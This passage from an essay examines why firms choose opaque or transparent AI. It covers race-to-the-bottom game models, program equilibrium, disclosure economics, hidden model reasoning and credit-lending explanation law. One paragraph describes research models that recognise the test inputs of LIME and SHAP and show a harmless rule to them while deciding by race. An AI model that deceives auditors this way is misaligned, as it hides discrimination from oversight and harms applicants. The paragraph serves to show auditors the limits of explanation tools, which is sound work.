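The percentages depend on the assumed shapes of the curves, and the 0% is not a forecast. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, which is very few if the runner-up is close behind.

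The harmful information in the model is about who is ahead, so the result doesn't justify secrecy about how systems work. A developer could let an auditor read its system without telling rivals how good it is. Publishing the system would probably show rivals both how it works and how far ahead the developer is. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which matters because lower enmity always reduces the risk in their model.

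Askell and colleagues make a more conditional claim about companies. They treat responsible development as a yes-or-no choice, assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, and often assume that companies care only about profit. They call that last assumption implausible and use it as a kind of worst case. When one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same to keep their places. All of them may then finish in the same order as before, but with riskier products.

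Askell and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more likely if each firm trusts the other more, if the 50 or the 40 in the first table rises, or if the 56 or the 46 falls. Some of these changes work only in combination. For example, cutting the 56 to 49 removes greed but not fear, which produces a stag hunt. They still regard this as progress, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, and some changes solve only the stag hunt.

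They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If so, a race to the bottom happens because companies are competing and other people bear some of the harm.

At the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries racing towards AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives $A$, while the other receives $B$. A baseline country beats an accelerating one with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either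 country accelerates, both pay a cost $c$ for the added danger of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

The left-hand side is again the prize times the competitive edge. With $A=100$, $B=0$ and $x=0.4$, it equals 10, as in the two-firm example.

The models give different results when the cost is above 10. In the two-firm example, a private cost of 12 would make transparency the dominant choice. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a cost of 12 produces two stable outcomes, and so does a cost of 12,000. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger, so the other can accelerate too without raising its own cost, and doing so restores its even chance of winning. Fear of catastrophe can make restraint possible in this model, but only if each country also believes the other will hold back. This result assumes that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous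 than one. If the second added enough danger, it might have reason to hold back even when its rival was accelerating.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in each of which one country might finish. Cooperation is easier to sustain if the finish is probably far away and if both countries earn more in the meantime by going slower. But a country can punish cheating only if it can detect it, and Tran argues that the great powers can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments. Systems that inspectors could read might help, although an inspector who understands one system perfectly still doesn't know whether the country has another elsewhere.

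### When it pays to be readable

In all these models, a competitor gives something up by being careful or transparent, but being readable can also be an advantage. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the prisoner's dilemma so that each player submits a computer program, which can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One program in the paper cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

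For the two firms, the rule would be to use the transparent system if the rival has published exactly the same rule, and the opaque one otherwise. If both firms publish this rule, both use transparent systems and get 50. A firm that publishes anything else faces an opaque rival and gets at most 46. Neither firm can gain by changing its rule, so both stay transparent even in a single contest, without a bonus or the prospect of future contests. A firm that kept its rule secret would also get at most 46, because its rival would see no matching rule and use the opaque system.

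The firms need to be able to read the rule for choosing a system, which is different from the system itself. Tennenholtz's program only compares two texts, so it doesn't have to analyze how the other program works. Two neural networks could check that their weights were identical even if nobody could follow either calculation. The players have to reveal their programs, but those programs can be arbitrarily complex.

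A truce that depends on the firms' programs having identical text is fragile, since an extra space in one program would trigger the punishment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using programs that try to prove things about each other, so they can cooperate even if they are written differently. Complexity matters much more in this version, because a proof about a few lines of logic may be easy to find, while a useful proof about how a large neural network will behave is usually far too hard for anyone to find.

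Visible rules also don't guarantee a good outcome. Tennenholtz proves that they can support any feasible result in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the other were trying to minimize its payoff, which is 46 in the two-firm example. For instance, it is stable for A to use an opaque system in a random 30% of contests while B is always transparent, which gives A 51.8 and B 47. It is also stable for both firms to be opaque. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, any ordinary equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players submit programs that always make the same moves, whatever they read. Tennenholtz's theorem applies to pricing as well as safety, so firms that could read each other's rules might use them to keep prices high.

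Even experts can find it hard to predict how institutions will interact when they can read each other's rules. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives examples of institutions that can fully see each other's procedures and do the opposite of what one would expect, such as cooperating when they seem bound to clash.

In practice, others also need proof that a system follows its published rule. Clifton imagines two robots that exchange code and then each press a button. Unless somebody can verify that the code controls the robot's finger, a robot can show a cooperative program and then press the uncooperative button. Visibility can also encourage threats. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other driver to swerve, but only if the other driver sees it.

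*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests the idea experimentally by having language models write the programs. The models produced code that analysed an opponent's program and adapted to it. A model can be completely opaque and still submit a short program that its opponent can read. This may be the more practical route for firms whose best systems are neural networks, because they could leave the network opaque and put the promises that rivals need to check into simple code around it. But this would help only with behaviour that the simple code controls, and it would not tell a loan applicant why the network turned her down.

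### What if the rivals are mistaken?

Competitors act on the edge they think opacity gives them, and they may be wrong about it. If the true edge in the two-firm example were 3 points, an opaque system would gain a firm 3 points and lose it 4, so transparency would be the dominant strategy. But if both firms believed the edge was 10 points, they would still choose opaque systems and get 46 each. A good benchmark could correct their mistake without a treaty or tax.

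Askell and colleagues accept that mistaken beliefs like this cause some collective action problems, and that correcting the beliefs can solve them. Their examples are rivals who think their interests conflict more than they do, and rivals who care about getting ahead of each other when they should care about how well they do themselves. They also warn that hostile talk about AI development can be self-fulfilling. This could easily happen in a stag hunt. If a firm needs a 75% chance that its rival will be transparent, but comes to think the chance is only 70%, it will go opaque and confirm its rival's doubts.

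The advantage of being first may also be smaller than people suppose. Askell and colleagues cite research arguing that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way, but they note that their results could change if perceptions differed or if moving second were an advantage. They also suggest that haste could cause small accidents, leading to a public backlash that slows the hasty country down.

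None of this measures how often real competitors misjudge the performance advantage of opaque systems. Lenders could plausibly make this mistake because the performance gap in lending seems small, and a lender can check by testing opaque and interpretable models on its own records. The mistake is much less plausible for a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot, which has no interpretable substitute.

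Large prizes also make it rational to act on an edge that probably doesn't exist. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 5% chance that opacity raises its odds of winning by 10 percentage points, and that otherwise it makes no difference. With a prize of 100, the opaque system adds 0.5 on average and costs 4, so the firm stays transparent. With a prize of 1,000 it adds 5, so the firm goes opaque. To change that decision, a critic would have to persuade the firm that the chance is below 4%, which is hard to do with a benchmark when the firm is worried about a technology that nobody has built yet.

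## Do customers reward firms for transparent AI?

One version of the two-firm example assumed that customers buy more when they can inspect every product. If customers instead paid extra for a single firm's transparent system, that firm wouldn't need its rival to cooperate. An opaque system gains each firm 6 whatever the other does, so a premium of more than 6 would make transparency the better choice. People tell researchers that they want AI they can understand, but they lean towards accuracy when they have to choose. Some people who use AI at work would rather not see its reasons.

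### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each system be explainable, even if it was accurate. The median rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68.

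A further 84 people rated different versions of the same five uses, such as allocating vaccines and hiring staff. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points, and scarcity of the vaccine or job raised it by 0.49. Another 261 people rated systems that were between 60% and 90% accurate, and the average rating never fell below 3.72.

None of these studies made people give up accuracy to get explanations. In the next study, 112 people had to set a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though these conditions had made people care more about explanations. A representative sample of 1,344 Americans gave similar results, but the effect of stakes and scarcity was tiny.

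Participants leaned modestly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers in both studies. One end of the slider was also an AI that nobody would buy, so someone who stopped near the middle gave up far more accuracy than the point or so that may separate a good scorecard from a neural network. The results therefore don't show that people would reject a readable credit score for being slightly less accurate. They also don't show that anyone would pay for one, since Nussberger and colleagues measured attitudes, not purchases. The researchers warn that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it more attractive.

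*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, which Hatherley and colleagues cite, describes two British citizens' juries. Each had 18 members and spent five days comparing three systems. Outside healthcare, the jurors valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because people can use an explanation to improve their prospects. A rejected applicant can apply again with the reasons in mind, whereas a patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right. Thirty-six jurors are too few for a precise estimate, but demand for transparency probably does vary this much between uses.

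The people who want an AI system's decisions explained often don't choose the system. Borrowers compare interest rates and rarely know what model a bank uses, and defendants have no say in whether a court buys COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Developers usually sell to the organizations that deploy their systems, such as the bank or the court.

### When the user would rather not know

A deployer's staff may have something to lose from an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private American lender. The study had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). They saw pairs of real $10,000 loan requests from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's default risk below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the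 safer borrower, or override it and fund both. Some earned a bonus that depended on repayment, and others earned a fixed amount.

About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were keener on the predictions and more likely to skip the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped them about 10 percentage points more often than the others. The difference almost disappeared when an arbitrary detail replaced the borrowers' race and gender. (Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), specified whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even.)

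These participants seem to have avoided finding out that the AI had marked someone down for being a woman or not being white, because knowing this would have made it harder to follow the profitable advice. They were not simply avoiding extra reading. Participants who saw an explanation that revealed the bias were 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both borrowers, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*.

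The bonus was only a dollar, and the participants were not professional lenders. Loan officers have more to gain from a profitable decision, but also more to fear from a discrimination claim, so the effect at a bank could be larger or smaller. The effect may also be limited to explanations that people can choose not to open. A lender that uses a published scorecard can't as easily avoid knowing its criteria.

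In Chan's second experiment, people undervalued explanations even though profit and fairness did not conflict. An AI had labelled a borrower high-risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because participants who learned that the AI had penalised the gap would know to discount the high-risk label. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explained this reasoning to them. Companies that sell readable systems may therefore need to teach customers how to use explanations before charging for them.

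### The adviser that gives no reasons

Reputation can also make an unexplained recommendation easier to accept. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor who thinks a scan is clear when the AI flags disease. She may have missed a shadow that the AI detected (an "attention difference"), or she may have seen the shadow and dismissed it (a "comprehension difference"). She can easily accept the first kind of correction because anyone can miss a shadow, but to accept the second, she has to concede that the AI is a better judge than she is.

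Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a doctor treats a patient if she thinks the chance of disease is at least 50%. She would put the chance at 80% if the AI pointed out a shadow she had missed, and at 40% if it relied on one she had dismissed. The two cases are equally likely. If the AI shows its evidence, she treats only in the first case. She is right 80% of the time in that case and 60% in the second, or 70% overall. If the AI gives only its verdict, she puts the chance at 60% and always treats. The AI is then more persuasive, but she is right only 60% of the time.

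Li and colleagues explain how opacity could improve decisions by considering a doctor's concern for her career. Doctors with good judgement rely on it and often overrule the AI. A weaker doctor who wants to look like them overrules it too, even when she suspects it is right. If the AI gives no reasons, good doctors follow it more often, so weaker doctors can follow it without looking weak. This benefit can exceed the loss from not seeing the evidence behind the AI's recommendation. Not seeing that evidence can also lead a doctor to order another test, because she can't use it to judge the recommendation.

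These results come from a mathematical model with rational doctors and conflict with Hatherley and colleagues' worry that doctors will ignore a system they can't read. A hospital's choice might depend on how closely it watches its doctors. Li and colleagues also find benefits in hiding whether the doctor deferred to the AI. A hospital that did this could keep the readable system and still protect the doctor's reputation, but would have more trouble noticing if a doctor used the system badly.

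### Why silence ought to look bad

Even customers who don't care about transparency for its own sake might reward it as proof of quality. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that good sellers will reveal what they know, and that buyers will then assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

Suppose products are spread evenly in value between 0 and 100, and only the sellers know each product's value. If no seller reveals it, buyers pay 50 for any product. Sellers whose products are worth more than 50 then gain by revealing this. Once they do, any product whose value is still undisclosed must be worth between 0 and 50, so buyers pay 25 for it, and sellers with products worth more than 25 reveal their value too. This "unraveling" continues until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing. By this argument, no law is needed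 to make firms disclose.

It matters a lot whether disclosure is free. Let it cost $c$, and let $t$ be the value below which sellers stay silent. Buyers pay $t/2$ for a silent product, and a seller exactly at $t$ is indifferent, so

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad t = 2c$$

When disclosing quality costs 10, the bottom fifth of sellers don't disclose. At 30, sellers with quality below 60 don't, and at 50 or more nobody does, so silence is no longer a sign of a bad product.

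Sellers also have to know what they are selling, and the developer of an opaque system may not. The developers of the chest X-ray network could have sold it in good faith without knowing that it relied on the word "portable". Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad news can stay silent because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers with no news. If half the sellers in the example don't know their product's value, those who know that theirs is worth less than about 41 stay silent even though disclosure is free.

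The buyer must also be able to check the claim. A bank can test a vendor's model on its own past loans, so the vendor can prove that an opaque system is accurate, at least on similar cases, but can't easily prove that it has no hidden faults. Unraveling may therefore work quite well for accuracy, which many buyers already put first, but badly for the problems that inspection is supposed to catch.

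For the market to reward transparency, buyers also have to be suspicious enough of firms that disclose nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system every few years gets very little such feedback, and a rejected borrower, who never learns whether she would have repaid, gets even less.

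Finally, the argument assumes that buyers agree about what makes a product good. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and customers value them differently, a firm may keep quiet even if its product is good and disclosure is free, because better-informed customers may compare rival products more closely and force prices down. Buyers of AI systems also have different priorities. One hospital may care most about accuracy and another about being able to defend a decision.

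An independent certifier could solve part of the problem by inspecting a system in private and publishing a verdict. The seller would not have to show its model to rivals, and the buyer would not have to understand it. But a certifier that sellers pay has a reason to judge them leniently, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) examines whether certifiers report accurately.

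### What a firm loses by publishing

Disclosure can hurt a firm by helping its rivals. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that even explanations of single decisions can leak trade secrets, and that someone who collects enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model. For a simple model, very few may be enough. A rival who knows that a lender uses a weighted sum of ten inputs can work out the ten weights and the constant from the scores on eleven well-chosen applications. If each reply also lists how much every input added to the score, one application may do.

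A bank that explains its decisions bears this cost alone, while much of the benefit goes to applicants, researchers and other lenders. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose treating explanations of credit scores as a public good, which markets tend to undersupply because people can benefit without paying.

Secrecy is worth even more in trading, because competitors who copy a strategy also reduce its profits. If a fund has found a pattern that predicts when a share will rise, others who learn of it will buy earlier and push up the price before the fund can profit. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff followed 97 published predictors of share returns. Average returns were 26% lower after the original researchers' data ended, which suggests that some of the patterns had been flukes, and 58% lower after publication. Funds have this reason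 for secrecy whether they use a one-line rule or the complex models that Kelly and Nagel disagree about.

The other common reason for secrecy is that the people a system judges may game it. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) notes that Fair Isaac keeps its exact credit formula secret for this reason, and that Google keeps changing its secret search rankings. Rejected applicants can learn from an explanation which change would have won approval, but so can people who want to cheat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the explanations easiest for applicants to act on are also the most useful for gaming.

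Security experts have long argued about secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals the design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw on this tradition in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* to argue for more open AI. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because attackers can still find the flaws, and outsiders who could have reported them never get the chance.

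The comparison with ciphers is limited, however. A good cipher can be public because its safety rests on a short secret key that the user can change, but a credit score has no key. If closing an old account lowers the score, anyone who knows the rule can keep the account open, and the lender has no bug to fix. The security argument is much stronger for finding errors in a system than for stopping people from gaming a rule that works as intended.

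### When publishing the rule helps the firm

Wang and colleagues challenge the assumption that gaming always hurts the firm. In their model, an employer wants to hire strong applicants but can't observe which ones are strong. It sees one feature that makes people more productive and takes some effort to improve, and another that only correlates with talent and takes almost no effort to fake.

Suppose the first feature is a training course and the second is the web browser an applicant uses. A job is worth 10 to an applicant. The course costs a strong applicant 6 and a weak one 12. While the model is secret, the browser already helps the employer pick out strong applicants, so strong applicants have little reason to take the course. Once the employer publishes the model, everybody switches to the browser it favors, and the choice of browser no longer helps to identify strong applicants. They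 now take the course to stand out, but weak applicants don't, because it would cost them more than the job is worth. The employer has lost a good predictor, but it hires only strong people, and all of them are trained.

If the course cost weak applicants only 8, they would take it too. The employer could no longer tell the two groups apart, but it might still gain if the course made everyone productive enough. Wang and colleagues also find that a firm may have more reason to publish its model when the easily faked feature is a strong predictor, because talented people then have the least reason to improve under a secret model.

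Publishing doesn't necessarily help applicants. In the first case, strong applicants pay 6 for a job that many of them would have got anyway. Whether the firm prefers transparency or secrecy, applicants usually prefer the opposite. Both sides can gain from publishing when the course is moderately expensive for everyone and useful enough to the employer.

The result depends on people being able to improve something that matters to the firm. SCHUFA's published scorecard partly meets this condition. Someone who starts paying bills on time to earn points has probably become a safer borrower, but staying with the same provider for the points probably doesn't reduce a person's risk. A bank's fraud detector doesn't meet the condition, because a thief who learns the rule will change the size or timing of his transactions, which doesn't help the bank.

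### Hidden reasoning in language models

Rivals of a company that sells language models can learn from the text of a model's reasoning without seeing the model itself. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and withheld the original. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons in the announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*.

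A few months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how valuable such text could be. Its R1 model displayed its reasoning in full. DeepSeek also used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, most of which contained worked reasoning. It then trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. A competitor with enough of another company's reasoning text could try the same thing.

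In May 2025 Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 models with summaries, and some software developers complained that they could no longer see why their programs went wrong. The same month, Anthropic began summarising long reasoning with Claude 4 and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Some customers evidently want to read the reasoning and may pay for it. Those who get only a summary have to trust the developer's account of the reasoning, which may itself be an incomplete record of what the model did.

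The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. It measures disclosure, not interpretability. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, compared with 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed some questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

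## Do legal duties to explain decisions change what firms build?

Customers rarely pay firms for transparency, but a law can make opacity more expensive. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and European law now gives applicants similar rights. These duties have changed what lenders tell applicants and have led some companies to limit their opaque models. There is much less evidence that the duties make lenders choose interpretable models, mostly because a lender can usually comply by giving a post-hoc explanation.

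### The American duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't merely say that the applicant's score was too low, and must cite factors it actually scored. The duty is otherwise light, because the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender can write "length of residence" without saying how it counted against the applicant.

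The commentary also describes permitted ways to pick the reasons, and they suit a scorecard very well. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose she has 100 points for payment history, where those people average 190, and 60 for the age of her accounts, where they average 100. She is 90 points short on payment history and 40 short on account age, so payment history comes first. A second method compares her with all applicants. If they average 210 and 180, she is 110 short on payment history and 120 short on account age, so account age comes first. Even a lender with a fully readable model therefore needs a convention for ranking reasons.

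In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, announced that lenders owe rejected applicants specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender can't say why it refused someone. The CFPB wrote in a footnote to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must be able to check that post-hoc explanations are accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI could not tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if it didn't describe the real one.

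The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, and a court could interpret them as the CFPB did in the circular. But no federal regulator now tells lenders considering an opaque model that its complexity does not excuse them from giving those reasons.

### What lenders and credit bureaus built

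Credit bureaus, which sell scores to lenders, are the clearest case of companies designing models around the duty to explain. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, mention that the need to explain decisions pushed Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce more explainable reasons. Equifax's model, NeuroDecision, is a neural network in which each input can move the score in only one direction, so an extra missed payment can never help an applicant. Nobody can follow the network's whole calculation, but if a rejection letter gives missed payments as a reason, they did count against the applicant.

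The restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat where the real relationship bends. The duty seems to have improved how Equifax's model behaves, but the model is still opaque by the definition used here. Other companies have accepted fewer limits. Upstart, which assesses borrowers for American banks, uses machine-learning models with more than a thousand variables, and the people it turns down still get letters with reasons.

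Many lenders use scorecards, and the duty to explain decisions probably helped to keep them in use. But scorecards are also cheap and familiar, and the FICO competition suggested that they predict default about as well as opaque models on some data, so lenders might have kept them without the law. A better test would compare the models banks use to refuse loans with those the same banks use for marketing or catching fraud, where they don't have to give reasons. If the duty matters, the lending models should be simpler even where opaque models have the same performance advantage.

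### Explaining the decision and keeping the black box

These laws may not change what firms build, because a firm could buy the most accurate opaque model and attach a separate program that writes the reasons. In the two-firm example, a legal duty would change a firm's choice only if it added more than 6 to the cost of opacity. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, are free to download. If regulators accept their output, the duty adds almost nothing to that cost.

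The reasons such a program produces may also mislead people. Suppose a network takes 30 points off anyone who has both high debt and a new job, but nothing off people with only one of these. An applicant with both misses the pass mark by 20 points. SHAP, which divides responsibility for a score among the inputs, would attribute 15 of the lost points to each factor. The applicant might conclude that removing one factor wouldn't get her the loan, when removing either would restore all 30 points. A letter that named both factors without the points would probably satisfy Regulation B, but it still wouldn't tell her that removing either one is enough.

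A dishonest firm could produce much worse explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided by race alone, and designed them so that the explanation methods LIME and SHAP would give harmless-looking reasons. Both methods alter a person's data many times and measure how the output changes. The altered records often look unlike real people, so the researchers trained the models to recognise them and apply an innocent rule to them, while still deciding by race for real applicants. A regulator therefore can't rely on a firm's explanation program without testing the model itself on realistic cases. The trick requires intent, so it doesn't show that ordinary lenders' explanations are this bad.

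The objection is mostly right about what the law permits in practice, but Equifax's changes to its network suggest that the duty has some effect. A fairly small push could also be enough to change what lenders build, because the performance gap in lending seems small. If regulators required lenders to prove their explanations accurate, as the withdrawn circular did, doing so could easily cost a small lender more than a point of accuracy is worth to it. A large lender could spread that cost over millions of applications.

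### Model risk rules for banks

American banks have had a second reason to prefer models their staff could follow. From 2011, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called for independent experts to check whether each model was conceptually sound, which is much harder to do for a model they can't follow. Examiners could criticise a bank that ignored the guidance, although it was not a law.

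On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the general advice about testing, independent checks and monitoring, but describes it as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and says supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it. The agencies also rescinded the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) presents the change as a move to oversight that fits each bank's size and risks.

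Banking regulators' new guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It still covers other AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It therefore gives banks some advice on checking a boosted-tree model that scores applicants, but none on checking a language model that reads their applications. This is odd if the aim is to manage risk from models, since the language model is much harder to check. The OCC said the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, so the gap may close. In the meantime, banks using either kind of model must still give rejected applicants reasons.

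### Trading rules and the UK survey

Financial regulators set quite different requirements for AI that trades shares. Since 2010, the American market access rule has required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed set limits or look like mistakes. EU rules, in force since 2018, require firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Compliance staff need a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and a regulator can ask for a description of the strategy, but firms don't have to explain a trade to the other party.

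In August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code left on the eighth began sending unintended orders. Its programmers could read every line of that code, but a reliable way to stop the orders would have helped far more than an explanation of each one.

Rules that require tests and shut-off controls give a trading firm hardly any reason to choose a transparent system, because these safeguards limit the damage from opaque systems too. They may even make opaque systems more acceptable by reducing the losses from their accidents. This approach is sensible where the harm is a sudden loss that monitoring can detect, but it wouldn't work for lending, where monitoring wouldn't detect that a borrower had been wrongly refused.

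It is unclear how well financial firms understand the AI they use. The most recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 75% of the 118 firms surveyed already used AI. According to Lewis Silkin (2024), 46% said they only partly understood their AI, mainly because they used other companies' models, while 34% said they understood it completely.

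Firms assessed their own understanding, and "complete understanding" could range from following the whole calculation to knowing what the product is for. The stakes were also often low, with firms rating 62% of their uses as low importance and 16% as high. Only 2% of uses made decisions with no human involvement. Still, the figures suggest that a lot of opacity in finance comes from buying models from suppliers, and a bank can't fix that by hiring better statisticians if the supplier won't show them the model. Burges Salmon (2026) reports that a new survey, which also covers agentic AI, is under way and its results are due by the end of 2026.

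### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

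The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, largely settled the argument on February 27, 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was good. The court ruled (C-203/22) that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, since she couldn't be expected to understand it, but the agency might meet the requirement by telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

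An opaque model can meet that last standard quite easily, since a credit agency only has to rerun its neural network with the applicant's data changed. The ruling also means that a lender with a short, readable formula can't just publish it. The explanation has to make sense to the applicant, and whether it does depends less on the type of model than one might expect.

The court was stricter about secrecy. A company that considers the information a trade secret has to show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't let companies refuse automatically. This puts more pressure on the bank with the secret formula than on the bank with the neural network, because the first could fully explain its decisions but has chosen not to.

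SCHUFA may have changed its model under this sort of pressure. In December 2023 the same court had ruled, in another case, that a credit score counts as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so SCHUFA could no longer argue that only the bank made the decision. By spring 2026 it had introduced its published scorecard. The timing fits, but German consumer groups and politicians had criticised its secrecy for years, and SCHUFA may well have acted without the rulings. It is the only large lender or bureau discussed here that replaced a complicated score with one that people can add up themselves.

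The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further on paper. It classes most AI that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and Article 86 entitles people harmed by a decision to a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a bank employee makes with the AI's help. A bank therefore could not avoid the duty to explain by having someone approve every score and then claiming that no automated decision took place.

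In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 relies on the same list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little effect before those duties apply. Article 13 does not require high-risk systems to be interpretable models, and developers will no doubt argue that an opaque model with a good explanation tool is transparent enough.

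The Act's definition of AI could matter as much as its transparency duties. In 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that exclude some simple statistical systems from the definition, but lawyers disagree about whether credit scorecards are excluded. If they are, a bank could avoid the Act's high-risk duties by choosing a simple enough model. That would be a much stronger incentive than a duty to explain, because the bank would save money by choosing the scorecard. The new American guidance has a similar exception for simple arithmetic, but only if it isn't based on statistical theory, so most credit scorecards don't qualify.

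### Ban complex models or audit them?

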